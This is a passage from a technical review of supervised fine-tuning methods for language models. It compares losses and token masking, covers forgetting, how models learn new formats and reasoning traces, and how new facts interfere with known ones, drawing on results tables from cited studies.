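In an extreme case, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 2,000 passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero (*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*). The models became much worse by the usual measure, perplexity on unseen text, which rose from 13 to 103 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Yet the models wrote better after this training, according to human judges who compared their continuations of news, fiction and encyclopaedia texts with the originals. When Llama always chose its most likely next token, judges rated its longer continuations at least as good as the original 25.6% of the time before the training and 42.9% after it. Copying doesn't explain the gain, since fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, and blocking such copying lowered Llama's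 figure only to 41.2%.

The perplexity rose because the models had come to put very high probability on their top choices. Llama's average probability for its top choice went from 48% to 74%, which leaves little for the words another writer chose. This hurts a model's score on someone else's text, but it also kept the models from falling into the repetitive loops that spoil long passages.

Carlsson and colleagues did not test mathematics, coding or instruction following, so their models may have forgotten a good deal. They also used a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate at which Chen and colleagues saw small models forget a lot. Still, a model can fit a small dataset almost perfectly and become much worse at predicting other text without producing worse writing.

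### Which explanation fits which result

The table shows whether each explanation would lead one to expect the main findings.

| Finding | Unlikely tokens | Distance moved | Reasoning style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking unlikely tokens reduces forgetting | yes | yes | possibly |
| A lower learning rate reduces forgetting on the same data | not by itself | yes | not by itself |
| Pirate answers do little harm | no | unclear | yes, if only the wording changes |
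| Damage appears only under the teacher's tag | unclear | yes, if distance is measured under each tag | yes |
| The model's own answers, mixed in, prevent the damage | no | yes | yes |
| Small models forget after training on their own answers | no | partly | no |
| Scores dip and then recover with longer training | no | no | yes |

Low likelihood alone explains the fewest of these findings. Unlikely tokens may still contribute by moving a model far from its starting point, particularly when they consistently push it in the same direction. Style best explains the loss of long reasoning after training on another model's answers, but it doesn't explain why small models forget after training on their own answers. Distance from the starting model explains more cases, partly because it is a result of training that almost any cause of damage would affect.

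### What this means for the remedies

If the damage depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model, masks and small weights work by making the model change less. A developer can get the same effect from a lower learning rate, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or replay, and should try these first because they leave the new material in the data.

If the damage comes from style rather than perplexity, regeneration can still work because it puts the content into the model's own way of reasoning. A closely related model may be able to do the rewriting, as Qwen3.6-27B did. Another option is to keep the original demonstrations and mix in the model's own answers to other prompts. Masking unlikely words addresses style less directly, since an unfamiliar way of solving a problem can consist largely of words that are each quite likely.

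Under both explanations, isolated unlikely tokens may do little damage. In the heat pump example, neither the label "WORKING" nor the seven-year warranty requires the model to reason in a new way, and training on a few such tokens may not change its behavior much on other prompts. If so, removing them would keep the model from learning the format and the fact while preventing very little damage.

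## Learning new formats, languages and tasks

Sabbaghi and colleagues object that filtering, regeneration and down-weighting suppress behaviours the model hasn't learned yet. If they are right, these methods should do little harm when the starting model already assigns high probability to the training answers, and a lot of harm when it doesn't.

### From familiar to unfamiliar tasks

Li and colleagues trained models with either the standard loss, −log p, or 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT and so gives unlikely tokens little weight. The tasks were mathematics, medical questions, questions in seven languages that are scarce in pretraining data (including Wolof and Zulu), and the puzzles with letters drawn in text characters.

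In the table, "average p" is the average probability that the starting model assigns to the tokens in the training answers. The puzzle scores count exact answers, and the other scores are averages over several tests or languages. The medicine rows average the ten test scores directly because the paper's printed averages do not match them.

| Task | Model | Average p | Before | Standard loss | 1 − p |
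|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 22.7 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 28.6 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Seven languages | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Letter puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

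The loss that favours likely tokens does clearly better than the standard loss in mathematics, about as well in medicine, and worse on the languages and the puzzles. The differences in medicine fit the pattern, but they are small and could easily be chance. The standard loss was ahead there by 2.3 and 1.1 points for the two models with the lowest average p, and behind by 0.7 and 0.3 points for the other two.

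Average p measures how predictable the text of the answers is, not how well the model can do the task. Llama gave the mathematics solutions an average p of about 0.8 but solved fewer than 1% of the problems before training.

### What the mathematics result measures

The hard cut-off at p = 0.2 worked about as well as 1 − p in mathematics, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 38.2.

Li and colleagues also sorted the tokens by the probability the model gave them before fine-tuning, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on subsets of them. Training on only the most likely tenth beat standard SFT on all the tokens, and most of the harm from the standard loss came from the least likely tenth. The model already predicts the most likely tenth almost with certainty, so it can hardly learn a new method from them. The gain probably comes from greater reliability at what it could already do.

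Part of the contrast between the tasks may come from how the answers were sampled. Li and colleagues used temperature 1 for mathematics, which favours the more certain models that DFT produces, and temperature 0 for medicine and the puzzles. Coding is another familiar domain, but the advantage of 1 − p was smaller there. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 77.8% on four tests with 1 − p and 74.7% with the standard loss.

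Larger models seem to gain more from favouring likely tokens. Among models trained on 140,000 general instructions, a judge preferred the answers of the one trained with 1 − p in 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. According to the paper, only model size changed, but its appendix lists a learning rate of 0.00005 for the smallest model and 0.000001 for the largest. This difference may explain part of the trend.

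### Failing to learn the puzzles

On the puzzles, training with the loss 1 − p made the model worse. Li and colleagues also scored how closely each answer resembled the correct one, letter by letter. On this measure, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.9 before training to 10.2 after training with 1 − p, while standard SFT raised its score to 82.5. Slow learning alone would have left the score near 44.9.

A likely explanation is that DFT narrows the model's options, as it does when two continuations are both valid. Suppose that 10% of the answers begin with S, more than with any other letter, and the model cannot yet read the drawings. The loss 1 − p is lowest if the model begins every answer with S. The standard loss is lowest if the model gives S a probability of 10% and spreads the rest over the other letters, so the right letter still has some probability when the model starts to make out the shapes.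 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended with the same similarity score to two decimal places, 10.15, as they would if both gave the same fixed answer to every puzzle.

The model also fitted the training puzzles less well with 1 − p than with the standard loss, so overfitting is not the problem. When Li and colleagues varied the exponent a in the loss family (1 − p^a)/a, Qwen2.5-7B did best on the puzzles at a = 0.1, the value closest to the standard loss, and got worse quickly as a approached 1. On mathematics, accuracy rose until a was about 1 and then stayed level.

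This evidence comes mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The other three had an average p of 0.01 and solved about 1% of the puzzles or fewer even with the standard loss. Qwen2.5-7B's average of 0.07 was apparently high enough for training with the standard loss to work, though the model may also differ from the others in some other relevant way.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) treats each update as a move towards a target probability. The target is always 1 with standard SFT, but with DFT it is only 0.002 for a token that the model gives a probability of 0.001. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a consistent result on artificial data, where DFT narrowed the gap between training and test performance but could not fit highly complex examples well.

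### Languages, masks and noise

In the seven languages, the loss 1 − p slowed learning. Llama improved about half as much as it did with standard SFT, and Qwen about two thirds as much. Standard SFT scored higher in every language for both models, although by only 0.2 points for Qwen in Wolof. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. Both models began below that, so part of what they learned may have been to give a valid answer at all.

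Li and colleagues ran their main tests of the hard cut-off only on mathematics, so they offer no direct evidence of how masking affects learning a new task. On the puzzles, a cut-off would have left little to train on. Even Qwen2.5-7B's average p of 0.07 means that at most 35% of the tokens can have a probability of 0.2 or more. But masking does not always prevent a model from learning something new, as the earlier results on Amharic translation and an unfamiliar code library showed. In both cases, the model evidently learned much of the task from the likely tokens.

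Suppression clearly helps when the surprising tokens are wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions on which the model's accuracy was already 82%. Training on the original labels raised accuracy to 95.0% with the standard loss and 93.4% with 1 − p. When some labels were altered, accuracy fell to 27.0% with the standard loss, close to guessing, but still reached 91.6% with 1 − p. The paper describes the alterations as small, but a score near chance would be surprising if most labels were still correct.

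Li and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that which loss works better depends on the strength of the model. Their weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. But a model facing a new format usually gives high probability to particular tokens, such as those that begin an answer in ordinary prose.

If every token in the fine-tuning data were the right one, giving some tokens less weight could only slow the model's learning of them. Favouring likely tokens can therefore help only when some unlikely tokens are wrong or replaceable, or when learning them disrupts something else.

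### A tag that opens every answer

Fine-tuning more often aims to teach a new format than a new alphabet, and usually only a few of the format's tokens are unlikely. Sabbaghi and colleagues studied this case by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the 70,000 reasoning traces mentioned in the first section, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote for mathematics problems. Each trace has an opening tag, a long stretch of reasoning, a closing tag and an answer. They tested the trained model on AMC and AIME24. "One" again means the accuracy of a single answer.

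| Training | AMC, one | AMC, pass@8 | AIME24, one | AIME24, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.7 | 70.5 | 16.3 | 33.3 |
| SFT, one epoch | 49.2 | 75.9 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| SFT, two epochs | 52.4 | 80.7 | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| InfoSFT | 47.5 | 73.5 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| DFT | 38.1 | 62.7 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| SFT, then InfoSFT | 50.9 | 76.4 | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| SFT, then DFT | 33.6 | 59.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 |

Two epochs of SFT beat both weighted losses in every column. InfoSFT still helped on AMC, but the model never learned to write the opening tag, and its answers stayed much shorter than the SFT model's. DFT made the model worse on both tests. These results support the objection that Sabbaghi and colleagues raise against other methods, and show that it also applies to their own.

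The two-token model from the section on weights shows how a model can train twice on 70,000 answers with the same opening and not learn it. Sabbaghi and colleagues say only that the tag's starting probability is very low. If it were one in a million, SFT would need about 7 steps to raise it to 50%, InfoSFT about 33,000 and DFT about 500,000. InfoSFT is faster than DFT, but the difference doesn't matter in practice for a token this unlikely.

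To fix this, Sabbaghi and colleagues propose using the losses in sequence. One epoch of SFT makes the tags likely, and one epoch of InfoSFT then concentrates on the tokens of middling probability. This gave the best AIME24 results, but by a thin margin. Its pass@8 of 50.0% is 15 of the 30 problems, compared with 13 for two epochs of SFT, and the single-answer scores differ by a quarter of a problem. On AMC, two epochs of SFT scored higher. The schedule is therefore about as good as plain SFT here, and much better than InfoSFT alone. The gains from the second stage came early, with 50 steps of InfoSFT raising the AIME24 score by 3.5 points, or about one problem.

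Replacing InfoSFT with DFT in the second stage lowered accuracy on AMC from 49.2% to 33.6%, well below the starting model's. The tags should already have been likely after the first stage, so their low weight cannot explain the drop. Something else in the traces must depend on tokens that DFT down-weights.

### Words that change the course of the reasoning

Two studies of long reasoning traces suggest what those tokens are. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined which tokens still have a high loss after SFT on such traces. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, they include "Perhaps", "probably" and "Another", which introduce a new approach. In traces from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, they include "Thus" and "yields", which continue the current approach.

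A set of such words from DeepSeek-R1 had an average loss of 1.5 after training, equivalent to a probability of about 0.2, so they are far more likely than a new tag. They stay uncertain because a writer could reasonably continue in several ways at these points. DFT pushes a model towards the most common continuation, so a word that should appear a fifth of the time may disappear, and the model may stop trying other approaches.

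Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared the standard loss with the loss 1 − p on three sets of mathematics answers, with average lengths of 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The short answers were conventional solutions, while the longest contained many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Across four starting models, 1 − p did better than the standard loss when training on the short answers, but its results dropped steeply with the longest ones. With the standard loss, training on longer answers produced better models.

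The sets differ in source as well as length, and the models trained on the short answers for one epoch instead of three. Yu and colleagues also did not tune the settings separately for each loss. But settings alone can't easily explain a reversal within the same models, and the reversal helps explain why DFT's early successes came from short solutions.

After training on the longest traces with the loss 1 − p, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer on average, over twice the length of the traces. With the standard loss, they wrote about 14,000 and 13,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned the difficult transitions, including when to stop. The token that ends an answer occurs only once in 9,000 tokens, so a model has few chances to learn it if the loss gives it too little weight.

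The models mostly learned a way of working from the traces. Yu and colleagues trained some models only on traces that ended in a wrong answer, and these models improved about 95% as much in mathematics as those trained on correct traces. Training only on problems that the starting model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts gave gains close to those from a random set of problems. With only 512 correct traces, adding five wrong ones for each correct one raised a small model's average from 20.4% to 26.4%.

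A developer could discard many of these traces by almost any rule without losing the behaviour, because the remaining traces also demonstrate it. Down-weighting the same kinds of words in every trace is more harmful because it weakens all the demonstrations.

### Agents

When a model uses tools over many steps, its output mixes routine text with a few important decisions. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained two small models on records of an agent fixing software bugs. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts. The software tasks resemble the training data, and the tool-call test measures an ability the models already had.

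| Training | Qwen3.5-4B, software (of 89) | Tool calls (of 200) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, software (of 89) | Tool calls (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54 | 111 | 18 | 102 |
| SFT | 59 | 100 | 31 | 48 |
| DFT | 40 | – | – | – |
| KL penalty | 57 | 105 | 16 | 83 |
| limited steps | 53 | 112 | 12 | 108 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 111 | 27 | 110 |

After DFT, Qwen3.5-4B could no longer solve 14 of the 54 tasks it could solve before. Li, Liang and colleagues found that the tokens with the most weight were usually dispensable words or fixed parts of the protocol. The unlikely tokens were a mixture of stylistic preferences and the agent's important choices, so weighting tokens by their probability suppressed both.

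Restricting how far the model moves did not solve the problem either. Qwen3-4B-Thinking ended slightly below its starting score on software tasks both with the KL penalty and with a method that limits how much training can raise a token's probability relative to a recent copy of the model. SFT raised the score by 13 tasks. The previous section recommended trying such general restraints before discarding data, but they too can prevent learning if they are too strong.

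PG-SFT, proposed by Li, Liang and colleagues, tries to separate choices from style. The frozen starting model scores each of the agent's turns twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the agent's next action. The method adds up the probability increases for tokens that become more likely with the hint, then divides by the largest increase possible to get a number α for the whole turn. If a turn has two tokens whose probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.7 and from 0.2 to 0.3, the increases add up to 0.7 out of a possible 1.7, so α is 0.41. The training target then gives weight α to the demonstrated token and the remaining weight to the starting model's own prediction.

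PG-SFT gives an unlikely token a strong signal if it follows from the agent's decision, and a weak one if it is still surprising given that decision. On software tasks, PG-SFT matched SFT for one model and came within four tasks of it for the other, with no loss on tool calls. With a constant α of 0.35, about PG-SFT's average, Qwen3.5-4B stayed equally close to its starting point but solved only 50 software tasks. So it seems to matter which turns get the weight. The study covers two 4-billion-parameter models and few training runs, and a difference of five or nine tasks out of 89 is not large.

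The hint would not help with every new format. If the heat pump company's label "WORKING" is still unlikely after the model has read that the answer is 84 months, PG-SFT treats it as style.

### Traits that survive filtering

Removing examples of a behaviour does not always remove the behaviour. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to keep a model from picking up traits in SFT such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

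They started from OLMo 3 7B at a stage before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples. For each trait, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. The rankings were based on content and estimated influence rather than likelihood, and used another model's judgement, the model's internal activations, or gradients.

For most traits, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing the 10% that ranked highest for validating feelings did not make the model use such phrases less, even though only about 0.2% of the training examples pair "valid" with a word such as "feelings". When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Training only on coding problems still brought out most of the traits, though bold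 text and validating feelings were less prominent.

The ranking methods did work in an easier case. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless chats with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other topics too. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half of the data at random lowered this to 13.9%, while removing the half that a judge model picked lowered it to zero.

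Refusal was the exception among the ordinary traits. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it. Training on coding problems alone did not teach it, but adding the highest-ranked examples to the coding problems restored it.

Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT mostly elicits traits the model already has. Before SFT, OLMo 3 had trained on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning, including data from earlier assistants. It may have learned then that assistants use bold text and weigh both sides, so any training that makes it act as an assistant would bring out all of these traits. In support of this, making the starting model begin its responses with "Okay," moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model on every trait except refusal.

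To save computation, Rosser and Lee used about 1% of the usual SFT data, and only 49% of their model's responses passed a check for usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published version. So some of what they measured as a trait may be the ability to answer coherently. When they started from an earlier version of OLMo with less exposure to assistant data, filtering was somewhat more effective, as their explanation predicts.

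### Why a trait can survive where a tag does not

Two differences explain why bold text outlasted the deletion of every bold marker, while InfoSFT could not teach a tag that opened every answer.

The model's existing knowledge matters more. OLMo already associated bold text with assistants, so training on other features of assistant answers indirectly made bold text more likely. A new tag has no such association. Learning to solve equations or write politely does not make a model more likely to open with an arbitrary marker, so the only training signal for the tag comes from the tag itself. Refusal falls between these two cases because it depended on a limited set of examples that directly demonstrated it.

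The methods also differ in what they remove. If a quarter of the heat pump demonstrations were dropped, the model would still easily learn "WORKING" from the rest through SFT. A mask based on p would remove the label from every demonstration. This fits the loss of the invented users' coding habits under the mask that Tyagi and colleagues used, since general knowledge about programming would not have led the model to adopt those habits.

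A developer can get some idea of the risk before training by sampling many answers from the starting model, or by giving it a short opening as Rosser and Lee did. If the behaviour appears, a mask or a small weight will probably not prevent the model from learning it. If it never appears, the tokens that carry it need close to full weight, at least until they become likely. When the developer knows exactly which tokens these are, as with a fixed label, the simplest solution would be to exempt only those tokens from the mask.

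## Learning new facts

A developer can easily exempt a label from a mask if they know the model must learn it. Facts are harder to exempt because the developer first has to find out which ones the model lacks. A fact the model hasn't learned is usually unlikely under the model, and the model's own samples will rarely contain it.

Whether to train on facts the model doesn't know depends on the developer's aim, which may be to teach the facts, to teach the model to admit that it doesn't know them, or to teach a style of answering without changing what the model knows.

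### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether learning unknown facts makes a model worse at recalling known ones. They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a town is located. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

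| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | – | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | – | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

This method can count a lucky guess as knowledge, because 160 samples may well include the right answer by chance if a question has only a few plausible answers. The Unknown category still seems sound, since no fine-tuned model in the category-by-category comparison answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

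### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. Accuracy on validation questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

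test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 points. The measured drop was from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Questions about kinds of fact that were absent from training showed the same pattern, with effects less than half as large.

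Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped at the peak, but it prevented most of the decline when training continued. Early stopping therefore protects known facts without having to separate known examples from unknown ones, but it works because the model never learns most of the new facts. It is also harder to apply to a mixture of tasks that peak at different times.

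Training only on the best-known facts was not the best choice either. The next table compares equal-sized training sets, each drawn from one category, with a set that has the natural mix of categories.

| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 60.1 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 69.9 |
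| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 52.9 |
| natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts helped the model recall other facts that it only sometimes got right, and barely hurt its recall of HighlyKnown ones. A filter that keeps only the safest examples would discard the MaybeKnown facts. Sabbaghi and colleagues make a similar case for tokens of middling probability, although this result concerns whole facts.

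### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model develops a general habit of answering regardless of what it learned in pretraining. Later studies confirm the damage but suggest a narrower cause.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When it trained only on known facts, its accuracy ended at 96%.

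They then taught the model that invented places lie in particular countries. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases. After a million facts with realistic names, accuracy on known facts had dropped by 39 points, but with random identifiers it dropped by at most 4. The drop was smaller when more of each name was random. With 10,000 facts, it was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 for names with one random part, 3.8 for names with two, and 2.1 for fully random identifiers.

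The model had no way of knowing the right country in either case, so the novelty of the answers can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating the model as a memory that stores each subject as a vector. Learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer for an old subject by

learning rate × push on that answer × overlap between the two subjects' vectors.

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts the model's answer for Milan slightly towards Greece. Over many new facts, the random part of this interference grows with the square root of the product of the number of facts and their average squared overlap. Halving the overlap would allow four times as many facts for the same random interference. The researchers use the formula only to predict which facts do more damage, not to predict the amount of damage.

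Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that similar wording also spreads the loss of accuracy caused by new facts. They trained a model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions that used either these facts or new ones. When one type of question contained the new facts, accuracy dropped by 16.6 points on questions that shared 89% of its words but had a different meaning, compared with 6.7 points on questions that had the same meaning but shared 62% of its words.

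A few unknown facts did severe damage when the training set contained no known facts of the same type, such as which university a person attended. Including known facts of that type made the damage much smaller, though the model also got more practice with the type, which may explain part of the difference. As the damage increased, the person's name had less influence on the model's answer, as measured by attention weights.

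### Words that intrude into other answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied a related side effect, which they call priming, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They generated 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords. One text, about hurricanes, ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model generated the claim that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

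In each run, one text replaced one of the eight examples in the batch for 20 to 40 consecutive training steps. The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated sentences on the same theme. The keyword's probability in its own text before training predicted this score best of the eight measures Sun and colleagues tried. Priming was common when that probability was below about 0.001 and rare above it. The relationship held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, so differences in how rare the keywords are don't fully explain it. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the relationship.

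Two remedies reduced priming while the model still learned the text:

- **Rewording.** Extra sentences lead up to the surprising keyword and make it more likely when it arrives. This lowered the score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.
- **Pruning updates.** The researchers discarded the largest 8% of the parameter changes and kept the rest. In PaLM-2, this lowered the score by a median of 96% without harming prediction of Wikipedia text.

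Rewording was tested on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. Extreme cases tend to look milder when measured again, so chance may explain some of the improvement. But two other ways of expanding the same texts reduced priming less, so chance doesn't explain all of it. The mechanism remains unclear. Priming rose with memorisation in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

This is some of the best evidence that low likelihood itself causes harm, since raising the keyword's probability reduced the harm. It may still be compatible with the experiment on invented places, because an unlikely word may do the most harm when it follows familiar ones. The texts used ordinary phrases that also appear in the test sentences, whereas the random identifiers had little in common with anything the model had learned.

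### One fact under each remedy

Suppose a demonstration gives the reset code of the Corvane heat pump as 4719. The code is arbitrary, so the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1 and the whole code a probability of 0.0001. The table shows whether the model can still learn the code.

| Treatment | What happens to the digits | Can the model learn the code? |
|---|---|---|
| dropping high-loss answers | depends on the rest of the answer | often, if the answer is long |
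| masking tokens with p below 0.4 | all four leave the loss | no |
| rewriting with the reference in view | the model copies them | yes |
| answering afresh | right once in 10,000 attempts | hardly ever |
| DFT | weight of 0.1 | slowly, if at all |
| InfoSFT | weight of 0.48 | yes |
| EAFT | weight of about 0.77 | yes |

Dropping whole answers based on their average loss can remove a new fact when it is the entire answer but keep it when it is part of a longer one. Each digit has a loss of 2.3, so the answer "4719" has an average loss of 2.3 and could easily exceed a threshold. In an otherwise predictable answer of 50 tokens, the same four digits raise the average by only 0.18, so the answer would probably be kept.

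Rewriting makes the words around the fact more likely, but the code is still as unlikely as before when the model sees only the question. Ordinary SFT on the rewritten answer therefore still makes large updates to fit the digits. Sun and colleagues' style of rewording wouldn't help much here, because nothing leads naturally to an arbitrary number. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of on-policy self-distillation, the student learned little of the news because it had to generate the fact in its own answer. *MixSD* avoids this problem by mixing in tokens from a copy of the model that has the fact in its prompt.

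The two-token estimate from the section on weights suggests that DFT needs about four times as many steps as SFT to learn each digit. Competition between digits could make this worse. If the data gives codes for a thousand appliances and the model can't yet tell the appliances apart, DFT may settle on the most common digit for all of them, as it probably did with the letter puzzles. EAFT keeps most of the weight on these digits, but only because the model isn't already confident of an old code.

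Several results fit this account of DFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend ordinary SFT for new facts. Accuracy on such a test can also rise because a model gets better at recalling what it already knows, so the invented authors from the comparison of remedies are a cleaner test. DFT taught Qwen3-4B almost nothing about them. *PriFT* (2026) tracked token probabilities in one training example and found that many of the low ones stayed close to zero under DFT. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly argues that in medicine such weights suppress dense technical content along with stylistic noise.

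### Teaching new facts without losing old ones

A developer who keeps the new facts at full weight needs another way to protect the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's. They call this self-distillation, but they don't give the copy a demonstration, so it works as a KL penalty. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with SFT.

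EWC, LoRA and other limits on the parameters left accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for the KL penalty. In the translation experiments by Scholz and colleagues, EWC did best and the KL penalty did little. This is probably because Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty to the same kind of question they tested, while the abilities at risk in translation involved quite different prompts.

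Dang and colleagues instead saved some known facts for the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training was less effective. Later training can also undo earlier learning, so a developer should check that the model retains the new facts after this last stage.

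### When memorising single examples is necessary

Feldman's theorem, which the first section introduced, puts a price on leaving facts out. For any learner,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong).

A one-off example is a case that occurs once among the n training examples, and τ is how often we expect such a case to occur in future. In the calculation from the first section, the i-th most common of 50,000 possible cases has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and τ is about 0.47/n. One-offs make up 17% of the training examples, so getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error rate. Guessing among ten labels gets a tenth of them right, which reduces the increase to the 7 points given in the first section.

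The theorem and its extensions rest on several assumptions:

- Future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.
- The learner doesn't know in advance which cases are common, and a case's label gives no clue to its frequency.
- Enough of the data consists of cases that occur about once in n examples. If every case is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the one-offs costs almost nothing.
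- Each case has one right label. If some training labels are wrong, the given label must still be the most likely one, and the cost shrinks as it becomes less certain.
- When a case covers many similar inputs, learning one of them must carry over to the others.

The theorem shows that a learner must fit these examples. Fitting them requires memorisation only if the other examples don't reveal the answer.

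An arbitrary fact such as a product's reset code meets the last condition well, because it has one right answer that can't be inferred from other products' codes. Replaceable wording, such as an opening, does not fit the theorem because many openings are equally good. Facts that the starting model has already learned don't need memorising either.

The first assumption matters most in fine-tuning. If customers will ask about the products in the training set, each fact the model learns is useful. Gekhman and colleagues never tested the model on the facts it had trained on, so learning new ones could not directly improve its score. Their results measure the harm done by memorising, whereas Feldman's theorem quantifies the error added when a model fails to memorise.

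The theorem also does not account for side effects. A learner in Feldman's model can fit one case without getting worse at any other, whereas fine-tuning changes shared parameters. The results of Kaplan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. SFT taught the model about 95% of the new facts and lowered its accuracy on the old ones by 15 points. If the model knew almost none of the new facts at the peak, SFT raises overall accuracy when more than about one question in seven concerns the new facts. With the KL penalty, the threshold is about one in fifty.

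Feldman reports that in later experiments with image classifiers, removing memorised examples from training significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare things also lets a model combine them. For example, a model that has learned a pump's warranty period might use it to work out when a particular customer's cover ends.

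### Teaching the model to admit ignorance

Unknown facts are useful for reducing wrong answers if the developer changes their answers in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". When training stopped at peak accuracy, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% after ordinary training. The change removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%.

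Filtering out questions the model can't answer would remove the examples that teach it to say "I don't know". Masking unlikely tokens could have the same effect if the starting model rarely writes that phrase.

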